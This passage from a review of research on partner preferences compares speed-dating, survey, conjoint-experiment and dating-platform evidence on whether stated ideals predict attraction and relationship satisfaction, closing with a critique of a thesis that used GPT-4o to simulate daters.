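So far everybody has the same tastes. Now let the weight that people give each trait vary around 1 with a standard deviation of *s*. The level metric looks for this variation. If people report their weights perfectly, its coefficient is

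β3 = s / √[k(1 + s²)].

Suppose *s* is 0.3, so that people one standard deviation above and below average give the trait weights of 1.3 and 0.7. That is a considerable difference in taste, but the coefficient is only about 0.10 with nine traits and 0.06 with 25. If people's reports correlate at 0.5 with their real weights, these figures halve to 0.05 and 0.03. The significant coefficients from Queensland lie in this range.

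In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the coefficient fell even faster as the number of traits grew, because they gave each simulated person a tendency to rate everyone high or low. A generous rater gives high scores on all traits together, which adds variation to attractiveness that is unrelated to individual preferences. Without this tendency, their other settings would give a coefficient of about 0.07 for 25 traits, not 0.023. The coefficient would still fall as traits were added, but more slowly.

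Random influences on attraction make the effect of stated preferences even harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues simulated studies as large as their own, with nine traits. When stated preferences completely determined attraction, every simulated study detected the effect. As they added noise, the share of studies that detected it fell to 57% and then to 10%.

The argument does leave open the possibility that stated preferences have a real but weak influence on attraction. A study of 163 people could easily fail to detect an influence of the size found in Queensland. The comparison of men and women could also fail to detect it. They differ by roughly 0.6 standard deviations in how much they say they want looks or earning prospects, so if β3 were 0.05, their correlations would differ by about 0.03. The meta-analysis found overall differences of 0.03 for both traits, in the direction the stated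 preferences imply, although neither was significant.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated the largest of the earlier speed-dating studies with null results, which had 187 participants. If people simply followed their lists, with ten traits and no noise, the study would have detected the effect every time. The number of traits alone therefore can't explain the null result. People must also report their preferences imprecisely, or be attracted for reasons that their lists leave out.

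Eastwick and Finkel partly accept the many-traits argument, but add that it should apply equally to the large literature on sex differences, which also tests one trait at a time. They also doubt that attraction is a sum of separate traits, because one trait can change the meaning of another in a person you have actually met. For example, confidence may be charming in someone kind and off-putting in someone who isn't. Rating the importance of each trait separately can't capture these combinations.

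### Adding the traits together

If each trait carries a little information about individual taste, a measure that combines them should carry more. In the simplified model, differences in weights account for s²/(1 + s²) of the variation in attraction, regardless of the number of traits. When *s* is 0.3, that is about 8%. Simulations by Zhao and colleagues also support combining traits. When attraction depended on 25 traits, combined measures that included more of them predicted it better.

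The researchers tried four combined measures on the 561 participants with complete data. All four predicted attractiveness, two of them strongly. They then ran the trait-shuffling test described in the previous section.

| Measure | Coefficient in the real data | Share of shuffles with a result at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Trait appeal | 0.66 | 50% |
| Euclidean distance | −0.55 | 24% |
| Corrected pattern metric | 0.08 | 0.2% |
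| Raw pattern metric | 0.05 | 31% |

The trait appeal measure worked no better when each preference was paired with its corresponding trait than it did with a typical random pairing. It predicts attraction because it includes the partner's trait ratings, and people are attracted to partners they rate highly. The distance measure has the same problem because partner ratings vary more than ideals do.

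The corrected pattern metric is harder to judge because it passed the shuffle test and lost its effect only once the model included all the separate preferences and trait ratings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its success, too, was an artefact. They may well be right, but a coefficient of 0.08 is hard to detect with 18 other predictors in the model, so this result is weaker evidence against matching than the failures of trait appeal and distance. Either way, these data don't show that combining nine stated preferences usefully predicts whom a particular person will find attractive.

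### Predicting attraction before people meet

Dating companies ask about much more than nine traits. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested how well such questionnaires predict romantic desire. They used data from two sets of student speed-dating events, with 163 people in 2005 and 187 in 2007. Before the dates, the 2005 group completed 182 measures and the 2007 group completed 112, covering personality, values, well-being, self-rated traits and ideals for a partner.

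The researchers first split each rating of romantic desire into three parts. Suppose the average rating across all the events is 5. Maya gives her dates an average of 6, so she is 1 point more easily attracted than average. Tom receives an average of 5.5, so he is half a point more popular than average. We would expect Maya to give Tom 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5. If she gives him an 8, the remaining 1.5 points are her particular desire for Tom. A matchmaker would most like to predict this last part, which was the largest of the three in the data.

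Joel and colleagues then used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The method can find combinations that nobody specified in advance, such as an extravert appealing mainly to people who want an extravert or to people with low self-esteem.

| Part of attraction | Variance predicted from questionnaires before the dates |
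|---|---|
| How much a person desires others in general | 5% to 18% |
| How much others desire that person in general | 18% to 27% |
| Desire for one particular person | −5% to 1% |

A negative figure means that the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average every time. The questionnaires therefore helped somewhat to predict who would be popular and who would be choosy, but were almost no help in predicting who would particularly like whom. People who described themselves as attractive and desirable tended to be popular.

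The team also trained models on the 2005 sample and tested them on the 2007 one. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.19 for how much people desired others and 0.26 for how much others desired them. For desire for a particular person, the correlations were −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

When Joel and colleagues used ratings that people made straight after each date, random forests predicted 16% to 29% of this last part. The best predictor was how much chemistry a person had felt. People rated chemistry and desire on the same questionnaire within the same two minutes, so this result wouldn't help a matchmaker predict desire before a date. But it does show that a person's particular desire for someone has a consistent part, which the earlier questionnaires didn't capture.

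The many-traits argument applies here too. Joel and colleagues acknowledge that particular desire might depend on a great many small combinations of traits and preferences, and that finding them could take many thousands of participants. Their samples were also too narrow to show how well age, religion or social background would predict attraction among a wider group of people, because the participants were students of about the same age at one university.

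The study's test is also harder than those in the other speed-dating studies, where daters judged whether a partner was funny or ambitious after meeting them. Joel and colleagues had only the partner's own description. A woman may be drawn to funny men but not to a man who calls himself funny, because she doesn't find his jokes amusing. A dating service that relies on questionnaires has the same problem.

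## What predicts satisfaction with a partner one already has

Ideals might matter more in a relationship than at a first meeting, because people have had time to learn what their partner is like and notice what is missing. Older studies seemed to support this, but the difference they found could come from how they measured matching. Eastwick and colleagues' 2019 paper on best practices reports that raw match scores typically correlate at 0.20 to 0.40 with outcomes in established relationships, while most tests at first meetings had found no link. Researchers who studied couples mostly used these raw scores, which partly reflect traits everybody wants, while researchers who studied first meetings mostly tested one trait at a time.

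### The 43-country study

Eastwick and colleagues put the same questions to 10,358 people in 43 countries in 2023 to compare the two situations fairly. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the design and analysis before anyone collected data. Of these people, 5,544 were in a relationship, with an average length of 6.3 years, and 4,152 were single. The rest gave inconsistent answers about their status and were included only in analyses of the full sample.

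Participants rated from 1 to 11 how desirable each of 35 traits was in an ideal partner. People in a relationship also rated their partner on the same traits, and single people rated whoever they most wanted a relationship with.

The outcome was the average of participants' ratings of six statements, including how romantically interested they were in the person and whether they would turn to this person first with a problem. The researchers chose statements that single people could also answer, so this is not an ordinary satisfaction scale. But in a separate sample of 418 people with partners, the six statements correlated at an average of 0.67 with standard satisfaction questions. One of the six statements is that the person is very much the participant's ideal partner, which comes close to asking about the match directly and may inflate the results a little.

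The table shows how many standard deviations the evaluation rose for each standard deviation increase in the match score. The last row gives the average interaction between an ideal and the corresponding trait.

| Measure | Everyone | In a relationship | Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pattern metric | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Match with the sample's average ideals | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Corrected pattern metric | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
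| Corrected pattern metric, with the average-ideals match in the same model | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Level metric, average of 35 traits | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The second row compares the partner with the average ideals of all 10,358 people rather than with the participant's own. It predicted participants' evaluations of the partner as well as their own raw list did.

The match with a person's own ideals also predicts how they evaluate their partner, but much more weakly than the match with average ideals. When Eastwick and colleagues put both scores in one model, the match with average ideals had a coefficient of 0.34, and the coefficient for the corrected metric fell to 0.11. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the match with average ideals alone accounts for about 14% of the variation in evaluations, and that adding the person's own ideals raises this to about 15%.

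Even the more generous figure of 0.19 is modest. If both scores followed a normal distribution, a person with an above-average match would have a 56% chance of giving their partner an above-average evaluation, compared with 50% if matching made no difference. For the raw metric, the chance would be 62%.

Matching also mattered no more for people in relationships than for single people, although several of the researchers had expected it to. The researchers also looked for cultural differences, because an earlier study of 472 people had found a corrected correlation of 0.22 in Taiwan and 0.05 in the United States. But the effect of matching did not vary consistently with measures of individualism, collectivism or how easily people can meet new partners. Of the significant interactions, 21 went in the predicted direction and 23 in the opposite one.

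### One trait at a time

The average partner trait had a slope of 0.27, so people evaluated their partner 0.27 standard deviations more highly if the partner seemed one standard deviation better on that trait. With the average interaction of 0.04, the slope is about 0.31 for someone who wants the trait one standard deviation more than average, and about 0.23 for someone who wants it one standard deviation less. Both people are happier with a partner who has more of the trait, and by nearly the same amount.

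An effect this small takes a very large study to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a correlation *r* at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / r² = 7.84 / r².

With *r* at 0.04, this gives 4,900 people. A fuller calculation that also includes the main effects of the ideal and the trait lowers this to the 4,475 mentioned earlier. Because the effect is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

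Religiosity had the largest interaction, at 0.13, and a study would need only about 470 people to detect it. On average, a partner's religiosity hardly mattered, with a slope of 0.04. Combining these gives a slope of about 0.17 for people whose desire for a religious partner is one standard deviation above average, and −0.09 for people one standard deviation below. So for religiosity, we can use a person's stated preference to judge whether more of the trait in a partner is likely to be good or bad for them.

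The other larger interactions were also for traits people disagree about, such as being reserved (0.09) or extraverted (0.07). Ideals for loyalty averaged 10.1 out of 11 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while ideals for religiosity averaged 4.8 with a standard deviation of 3.3. When nearly everyone gives a trait a 10, the answers contain little information about how people differ. For considerateness, the interaction was zero in the full sample and slightly negative (−0.04) among people with partners.

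These effects are small partly because people differ little in how much each trait matters to them. Each participant also rated three other people they knew, which let Eastwick and colleagues estimate how much a trait's importance varied from person to person. These differences accounted for an average of 3.1% of the variation in evaluations, and for no more than 5% for any trait. Even a perfect measure of how much someone cares about patience would add little to a prediction. Stated ideals capture only a fraction of these differences. An interaction of 0.04 corresponds to about 0.2% of the variation, although this figure comes from a separate analysis with one partner per person, so the comparison is rough.

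### Where stated and revealed rankings differ

People as a group described their tastes rather well. Eastwick and colleagues ranked the 35 traits by how desirable participants said they were, and again by how strongly each trait predicted evaluations. The two rankings correlated at about 0.85. Loyalty ranked first in stated desirability and second in predictive strength. Nine traits had the same rank in both, including supportiveness, which was third.

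The disagreements follow a pattern. People underrated sensual qualities and overrated some that make a person easy to live with.

| Trait | Stated rank | Revealed rank |
|---|---|---|
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |
| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |

Both sexes understated how much looks mattered, women more than men. Women's stated ranks for "attractive", "nice body" and "sexy" were an average of 13 places too low, and men's were about 6 too low. For ambition, financial security and a good job, women's stated ranks were about 4 places too high and men's about 4 too low. Heterosexual men and women had nearly the same revealed preferences, though their stated preferences differed. The slope for attractiveness was 0.46 for men and 0.45 for women, and the slope for earning potential was 0.27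 for men and 0.28 for women.

The revealed ranking probably reflects how much love affects each rating, as well as what people care about. A person who is in love may rate their partner as a good lover for that reason, but love is less likely to affect their judgement of whether the partner has a good job. The ranking therefore doesn't show that having a partner who is a good lover is what makes people happiest.

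### How people revise their ideals

A partner may influence the ideals people state while in a relationship. Gerlach, Arslan and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Validity and Adjustment of Ideal Partner Preferences*, tested this by following 763 German-speaking singles for five months. By the end, 258 had found a partner, although only about half of these called the relationship committed.

The researchers measured how far each person's ideals had moved towards the new partner:

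Adjustment = (First ideal − Later ideal) / (First ideal − Partner's trait).

Suppose a woman first rates her ideal partner's ambition at 6. She then meets a man whose ambition she rates at 4, and when the researchers ask again, she rates her ideal at 5. Her adjustment is (6 − 5) / (6 − 4) = 0.5, which means her ideal moved halfway toward her rating of him. A negative value would mean that her ideal had moved away from it.

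Ideals were less stable among people who had found a partner than among those who had stayed single. People lowered their ideals when their partner fell short of them, but showed no consistent change when their partner exceeded them. Random error in the first answers doesn't easily explain this one-sided pattern, because it should make low ideals appear to rise as well as high ideals appear to fall. One weakness is that the index subtracts how much of a trait the partner has from how important the trait is, so it counts a rich partner as exceeding the ideals of a man who rates wealth as unimportant, though he may not see it that way.

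The 13-year study by Driebe et al. fits with this. The association between how people saw their partners' traits and the ideals they stated in 2019 was 0.23. The association with their 2006 ideals was weaker, at 0.12 for former partners and about 0.20 for current ones. However, ideals can change for many other reasons over 13 years.

Happy people may be the most willing to revise their ideals to fit their partner. If a contented husband with an unambitious partner decides that he never cared much about ambition, his match score rises because he is satisfied. A survey that asks about ideals and satisfaction on the same day can't show whether a good match caused his satisfaction or resulted from it.

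### Ideals stated before the relationship

Eastwick and colleagues therefore recruited a separate sample of 1,585 Americans online. The participants stated their ideals in one survey, and about three and a half months later they described and evaluated a partner or desired partner in another.

| Group | Number | Raw pattern metric | Corrected pattern metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the same partner throughout | 709 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
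| Single at first, with a new partner later | 189 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Single throughout | 687 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Among people who found a partner after stating their ideals, those ideals predicted how they evaluated the partner as well as ideals did in existing couples. These people couldn't have fitted their answers to a partner they weren't yet with, so revised ideals can't explain the result. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.37 in a sample of 189. The model also didn't adjust for how well partners matched average ideals, an adjustment that almost halved the corrected effect in the main study.

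For people who stayed single, ideals from a few months earlier did not predict how they felt about the person they most wanted, but single people in the main study, who answered everything in one sitting, had shown an effect of 0.19. Eastwick and colleagues suggest that rejections in the intervening months may have changed the single people's ideals, or that people may see someone they like as fitting their ideals only when they have just been thinking about those ideals. If the second explanation is right, part of the 0.19 comes from the order of the questionnaire.

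The result for people who stayed single gives a matchmaker little hope of predicting how people will feel about someone they haven't yet dated. The result for new couples isn't a true forecast either, because participants stated their ideals in advance but rated their partner's traits in the same survey as their feelings. A matchmaker wouldn't have those ratings, because nobody knows before a relationship starts how kind or funny one person will come to find another.

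Evidence over longer periods is mixed. In the best-practices paper, Eastwick and colleagues reanalysed one of their earlier studies, in which single people had stated their ideals about 27 months before the follow-up. Among those who had since entered relationships, the average correlation between the raw match score and relationship outcomes was 0.19, but it fell to −0.04 after correction. The researchers withdrew their earlier conclusion that the study supported matching. In the 13-year study by Driebe et al., the corrected score was linked to commitment to a current partner but not clearly to relationship quality. Ideals may become less predictive over time, but the studies also differ in their traits, outcomes and participants, so the time interval may not be the reason.

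### The machine-learning evidence

Partner ideals are only one way people might differ in what makes them happy. Anxious people might need more reassurance, for example, or men and women might need different things. In 2020, Joel and colleagues used machine learning to look for predictors of relationship quality in 43 datasets on couples. As in their speed-dating study, the method could find combinations of predictors that nobody had thought to test.

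Such combinations added very little. Eastwick and Joel reviewed this study and similar ones on attraction and sexual satisfaction. They report that all the interactions with individual differences together probably account for 3% or less of the predictable variation. Gender was a poor predictor compared with other individual differences. Many things are associated with satisfaction on average, such as feeling understood and getting support, and these associations seem to be similarly strong for most people.

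It is harder to say which of these things matter most. Eastwick and Joel describe a study by Kim and colleagues (2024) that asked several thousand people hundreds of questions about more than 30 aspects of relationships. A single general factor accounted for what the answers had in common. People who were happy with their relationship rated trust, passion and everything else favourably, so using one set of answers to predict another partly means predicting satisfaction from itself.

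In another set of studies, Joel and colleagues wrote a deliberately meaningless questionnaire, with items such as "The daffodil in my relationship is close to ideal". It passed the usual statistical checks for a new scale. People who scored higher on it were more satisfied and committed from week to week, and their satisfaction increased over time.

Eastwick and Joel argue that the corrected pattern metric avoids this problem because it removes general desirability. That is a good reason to prefer it to the raw score, but a happy person may still see their partner as having the particular qualities that they themselves value, and subtracting sample averages wouldn't remove that bias.

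A partner's level of education is harder to reinterpret than their sense of humour, so if biased perception produced the matching effects in the 43-country study, the interaction for education should have been smaller than the others. Among people in relationships it was 0.03, the same as the average for the 35 traits. This suggests that biased perception doesn't explain all of the matching effects, although one trait isn't enough to show whether it explains the corrected score.

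### The dispute over matching

Garth Fletcher and colleagues proposed the ideal standards model in 1999. In this model, people judge a partner by how far he or she falls short of their ideals, mainly for warmth, attractiveness and status. Its supporters cite repeated findings that people are less satisfied, and try harder to change their partner, when the partner is further from their ideals. They also argue that speed-dating is a poor test of the model because qualities such as trustworthiness become visible only with time.

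Studies that follow single people into relationships find some link between their stated ideals and the partners they end up with. Campbell, Chin and Stanton (2016) compared singles' ideals with the traits of 38 new partners. The partners described themselves, so the participants' affection couldn't distort the ratings. Driebe et al. report that the correlations were small, at 0.14 and 0.16. Gerlach and colleagues found that earlier ideals predicted how people saw their new partner's attractiveness and vitality, at 0.48 for men and 0.18 for women, but found no clear link for warmth.

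These are correlations between ideals and traits, so they have the weaknesses described earlier. Eastwick and colleagues found another weakness when they reanalysed two speed-dating studies with 350 people. Participants who valued a trait tended to see more of it in everyone they met, with a correlation of about 0.16. A man who values friendliness may therefore describe his girlfriend as friendly because he describes most people that way.

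Daniel Conroy-Beam argues instead that people judge a partner as a whole, so testing one trait misses most of the effect of matching, and researchers should measure the distance between ideals and partner across many traits at once. The 43-country results support the first part, since a match across 35 traits predicted evaluations far better than a typical single trait did. The distance measure had a coefficient of −0.31 in that study, but a partner can also score well on it by having qualities that everybody wants.

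Driebe et al. tried to separate the two by controlling for how positively people rated their partner overall. A smaller distance was still associated with better relationship quality and more commitment, but no longer with relationship length. This is some evidence for Conroy-Beam's view. However, an overall rating doesn't show whether a partner's strengths are the ones that people in general value most, so shared preferences may still explain part of the result.

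The two sides disagree more about what should count as matching than about the data. If someone wants a kind partner, finds one and is happy, Fletcher and Conroy-Beam can fairly say that this person's ideals were fulfilled, even though most people want the same. But that doesn't show that asking this particular person what they wanted was useful. The corrected figures address that question, and they are probably too high because participants rated their own partners. Eastwick and colleagues suggest 0.10 as a cautious guess for the corrected correlation if partners described themselves, which a study would need 779 people to detect.

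None of these studies shows that ideals cause satisfaction, because none experimentally changed people's partner ideals. By 2019, Eastwick and colleagues knew of only three published papers in which researchers had done so, and none of the three tested whether the change affected how people felt about a partner.

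## What people choose from profiles: dating apps and conjoint experiments

Researchers can randomise the contents of a dating profile, though they can't assign people a partner at random. A conjoint experiment randomises several attributes at once, so the analyst can separate their effects on people's choices, even though attributes such as good looks and a good job may go together in life. Market researchers use the method widely, and *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 14,000 conjoint surveys a year.

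Respondents in a conjoint experiment choose between profiles and never have to say what matters to them, so the weights fitted to their choices are revealed preferences. Survey researchers often call the answers "stated preferences" instead, because the choices are hypothetical.

### How a conjoint experiment works

The researcher first picks the attributes and the levels that each can take. Suppose there are two attributes: the photo is attractive or plain, and the person has a dog or doesn't. This gives four possible profiles. A computer draws two at random, and a respondent picks the one they would rather date. After many respondents have made several choices each, the researcher counts how often people picked each kind of profile when it appeared. The results might look like this:

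| | Has a dog | No dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive photo | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Plain photo | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Researchers call the averages in the margins "marginal means". The difference between two of them is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is 65 − 35 = 30 percentage points for the photo and 60 − 40 = 20 points for the dog. This calculation needs only the randomisation, not a model of how people choose. Fitting the logistic choice model to the same data gives utility weights of about 1.55 for the photo and 1.07 for the dog.

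When two profiles differ only in the photo, a utility weight of 1.55 implies that 82% of choices go to the one with the attractive photo. The 30-point effect isn't the share of people who prefer that photo, because it also includes the half of pairs in which both photos are equally attractive and so can't decide the choice.

An attribute's weight also depends on which levels the researcher compares. If they replaced the plain photos with slightly better ones, the photo's effect would shrink, even though nobody's taste had changed. Respondents may also use one attribute to guess at others that the profile leaves out, so some of the dog's 20 points might come from people who assume dog owners are kind.

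Finally, the weight is an average over people, and strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose 40 out of 100 people want a dog owner above all else. The other 60 choose by looks and prefer someone without a dog only when the photos are equally attractive. Having a dog then raises a profile's chances by 50 percentage points in the first group and lowers them by 25 in the second. The average effect is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = +5 points, even though most people would rather not date a dog owner.

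Such averages don't show whether a person's stated preferences predict their own choices. To test that, researchers would also have to ask each respondent what they want and compare the answers with that respondent's choices.

### Looks against everything else

*The relative importance of looks, height, job, bio, intelligence, and homophily* (Witmer, Rosenbusch and Meral, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment with 445 single dating-app users in Germany, aged 18 to 35. The cover story was that a company was developing a new app. Each participant saw 12 screens, each with three profiles of the opposite sex, and could match with one or none per screen, for a total of 5,340 decisions. Every profile had an AI-generated photo, a height, a job, an IQ score between 80 and 120, and a short bio from a real Tinder profile. Other people had already rated how attractive the photos, jobs and bios were.

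The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each attribute raised a profile's chance of selection from a baseline of 25%.

| Attribute | Coefficient in the logistic model | New chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of the photo | 0.80 | 43% |
| IQ score | 0.12 | 27% |
| Attractiveness of the bio | 0.11 | 27% |
| Height | 0.05 | 26% |
| Attractiveness of the job | about 0.03 | 26% |

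The effect of the job was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also slightly preferred people who resembled them in looks, intelligence or height, with coefficients of 0.06 to 0.08.

The experiment shows that looks dominate the part of choice that people share, but it reveals much less about individual taste, so it doesn't establish that people hardly care about bios and jobs. The raters agreed moderately about photos but hardly at all about bios and jobs. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if all raters gave the same scores, was about 0.24 for photos and between 0.02 and 0.08 for bios and jobs. The women's photos had average ratings from 2.9 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while their bios ranged only from 3.7 to 4.7, so a bio one standard deviation above average was only slightly more popular than the others. Particular bios may have attracted some participants and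 put off others, and these reactions would cancel out in the average.

Men selected more profiles than women, but the attributes affected both sexes' choices similarly. Witmer and colleagues had predicted four sex differences and found none. The 95% interval for the sex difference in the effect of looks ran from −0.13 to 0.05, so a difference of more than about a sixth of the overall effect is unlikely. Greater height helped women's profiles as well as men's. The similarity between the sexes agrees with the speed-dating results, although Witmer and colleagues acknowledge that an app may lead both sexes to think about short-term partners, for whom looks matter most.

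### Party and tolerance in British profiles

A larger British experiment did find sex differences. For *Sleeping with the enemy* (2025), Sleiman, Melios and Dolan recruited 3,000 unmarried UK residents aged 18 to 40, who each completed 16 choice tasks. The profiles had eight attributes with two levels each, including an attractive or unattractive photo and support for Labour or the Conservatives. They also showed whether the person was "open to match with anyone" or rejected supporters of the other party.

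Supporting the respondent's own party raised a profile's chance of selection by 18.2 points, the same as an attractive photo did. Being open to everyone raised it by 19.9 points, and having a degree by 6.8. Openness mattered more in profiles from the other party (28 points) than in those from the respondent's own (12 points). But because it also helped profiles from the respondent's own party, it seems that people weren't only avoiding those who would reject them.

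Party support can also be a clue to other things, such as a person's values or diet. Earlier experiments often varied only the party, so respondents could guess the rest. Sleiman and colleagues reduced this guessing by including ideology, race, education and diet in the profiles, and party still had a large effect. Party and looks had equal effects with these particular profiles, but looks would probably have had the larger effect if the photos had been more extreme.

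Men and women responded differently to several attributes:

| Attribute | Effect on men's choices (points) | Effect on women's choices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive photo | 25.7 | 14.9 |
| Degree | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Tall | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Progressive rather than traditional | −2.9 | 10.5 |

The difference between men and women in how much looks mattered is too large to reconcile easily with the German results. One possible reason is that the German profiles contained no politics. If many of women's choices depend on politics when profiles include it, looks can affect fewer of them. The samples and photos also differed, so neither study settles whether looks matter more to men than to women when they choose from profiles.

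### What users do on real platforms

People in these experiments couldn't go on a date with the person they chose, but records from dating sites show what people do when they can. In *What Makes You Click?* (2010), Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely analysed three and a half months of activity in 2003 by 3,702 men and 2,783 women on a dating site in Boston and San Diego. These users viewed almost 800,000 profiles. Men sent a first e-mail to 12.5% of the women whose profiles they viewed, and women sent one to 9% of the men.

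The researchers assumed that users write to someone when that person's appeal exceeds a threshold. They estimated a separate threshold for each user, so that two users could have the same tastes even if one was much choosier. They also checked whether users avoided attractive people for fear of rejection, which would hide their real preferences. Users had reason to fear it, since 71% of men's first e-mails and 56% of women's got no reply. But even the least attractive users were more likely to write to better-looking people, and the estimated deterrent effect of rejection was close to zero.

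Looks mattered to both sexes. Men were 10.7 points more likely to write to a woman in the second-highest tenth for looks than to one in the lowest tenth. For women choosing men, the difference was 7.9 points. Income mattered more to women than to men. Earning $150,000 to $200,000 rather than $35,000 to $50,000 raised a man's chance of getting an e-mail by 8.9 points and a woman's by 3.9.

The main weakness of site records is that nobody randomised the profiles. Hitsch and colleagues could control for dozens of recorded attributes, but not for what users wrote in their essays. If men with high incomes also wrote more appealing essays, the estimated effect of income would include some of the effect of the essays.

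The site had also asked users about their preferences for a partner's ethnicity, so their answers can be compared directly with their choices. Among men, 80% said that ethnicity didn't matter, and these men showed no preference for their own ethnic group when they sent e-mails. The 17% who said they wanted a partner of the same ethnicity were about 10.6 points less likely to write to women of other ethnicities. Men's answers therefore predicted their behaviour rather well. Among women, 55% said that ethnicity didn't matter and 42% wanted a partner of the same ethnicity, but both groups were about 8.3 points less likely to write to men of other ethnicities. For most women, their answers did not help predict whom they would contact.

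The men may have followed their stated preferences less closely than this result suggests. Users first saw a list of short profiles, often with a small photo, and then decided which to open. The analysis covers only the profiles they opened, so a man who said that ethnicity didn't matter but rarely opened the profiles of women from other groups would still appear consistent.

Search filters cause a similar problem. If a woman filters out everyone over 40, the records contain no rejections of men over 40, and age will seem to matter less to her than it does. Platforms also differ in the filters they offer. *The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages* (2026) says that Tinder lets users filter by basics such as distance but not by race or education, and suggests that people may choose a platform partly because of such differences. Users of one app may therefore have different preferences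 from users of another.

More recent platform data also suggest that looks matter. PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how vibe and beauty interact* describes a study in which the best-looking men could have about twice the match rate of the least good-looking.

### Do hypothetical choices match real ones?

The best-known test comes from Swiss citizenship votes. Until 2003, some municipalities held secret ballots on individual applications, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto showed 1,979 citizens of these municipalities profiles of invented applicants, described by the same attributes. They then compared 21 attribute effects in the survey with those in the real votes.

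| Survey design | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 |
| Two applicants in short texts, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 |
| One applicant in a short text, accept or reject | 4 | 17 |
| Students and university staff: two applicants in a table, choose one | 7 | 28 |

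In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey design reproduced this penalty almost exactly, even though respondents might have wanted to hide their bias and the votes had taken place more than ten years earlier. The design with a single short text looked most like the real leaflet but missed most of the penalty. Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two applicants made people pay more attention. With a single text, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the best design.

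Even the best design implied that voters would reject only 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. A conjoint study can therefore estimate the relative effects of attributes well and still be wrong about how often people say yes.

The Swiss voters were also choosing from written descriptions. The study shows that hypothetical choices can match real ones when people have the same information in both cases, but not that choices from profiles match the choices people make after meeting someone, when they have far more information.

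### When people give two answers to the same question

Conjoint choices contain a lot of noise. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint studies in political science and, at the end, asked the first question again with the two options on opposite sides. Respondents picked the same option only 77% of the time on average, just a few minutes after their first answer. Across all the team's surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

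Suppose each answer has a probability *τ* of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

Agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

With 75% agreement, *τ* is about 0.15. Such errors pull every AMCE towards zero by the factor 1 − 2τ, so the correction is to divide by it:

Corrected AMCE = Observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ).

The divisor here is 0.71. If the British dating study had this level of agreement, the effect of sharing a party would rise from 18 points to about 26. The effects of the other attributes would rise in the same proportion, so their ranking wouldn't change.

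Comparisons between groups are less reliable. Suppose an attribute has an observed effect of 20 points among women, who give the same answer to a repeated question 85% of the time, and 18 points among men, who do so 70% of the time. After correction, the effects are about 24 points for women and 28 for men, so the order reverses. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among men and younger people. In their eight studies, correction increased about 82% of the differences between groups, reduced 12% and reversed 5%.

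The correction assumes that each person has a definite preference between any two options, but someone who is nearly indifferent may pick A once and B the next time without making a mistake. Real choices probably contain some of this inconsistency too, and the uncorrected Swiss estimates came close to real votes. The uncorrected weights may therefore sometimes predict people's choices better, even though the corrected ones may better describe their preferences.

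People's answers to direct questions were more consistent than their conjoint choices. When Clayton and colleagues asked people about their party and policy views twice, about a week apart, 87% to 97% of the answers matched, compared with 80% of conjoint choices. Consistent answers aren't necessarily good predictors, but instability is a weak reason to trust people's statements less than their choices.

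### Simulated daters

Language models can make thousands of such choices cheaply, but their choices may not resemble people's. For a master's thesis, *Swipe Left, or Right?* (2025), Li used GPT-4o to create 760 simulated daters, each with a real profile from the dating site OkCupid. They evaluated one another's profiles in batches, picked one or none from each batch, and gave a reason. Education was the strongest predictor of a profile's popularity.

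This is very different from the German results, where looks dominated, and the British ones, where a degree mattered less than half as much as an attractive photo. The simulated daters saw no photos, so looks could not affect the results. Demographic attributes also explained only about 8% of the variation in popularity.

Li argues that the simulated daters behaved realistically because they acted in line with their assigned profiles and gave reasons like those people give. But a model trained on human writing could produce such reasons without weighing attributes as people do, and Li didn't compare the simulated choices with human choices on the same profiles. Without that comparison, the education result is evidence only about GPT-4o's choices, and a dating company that used it to redesign profiles could easily make them worse.

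### From a chosen profile to a partner

A conjoint weight predicts which profile a person will pick, but few studies follow that person to a first date, and fewer measure how satisfied they are later. Hitsch and colleagues write that the ultimate test of whether their estimates apply to marriage may require data on marriages that began on a dating site. They mention that Lee (2009) followed clients of a South Korean matchmaking agency through several stages of dating until some of them married. This covers much more of a relationship than a swipe does, but marrying someone is still a choice, and it doesn't show how happy the couple will be.

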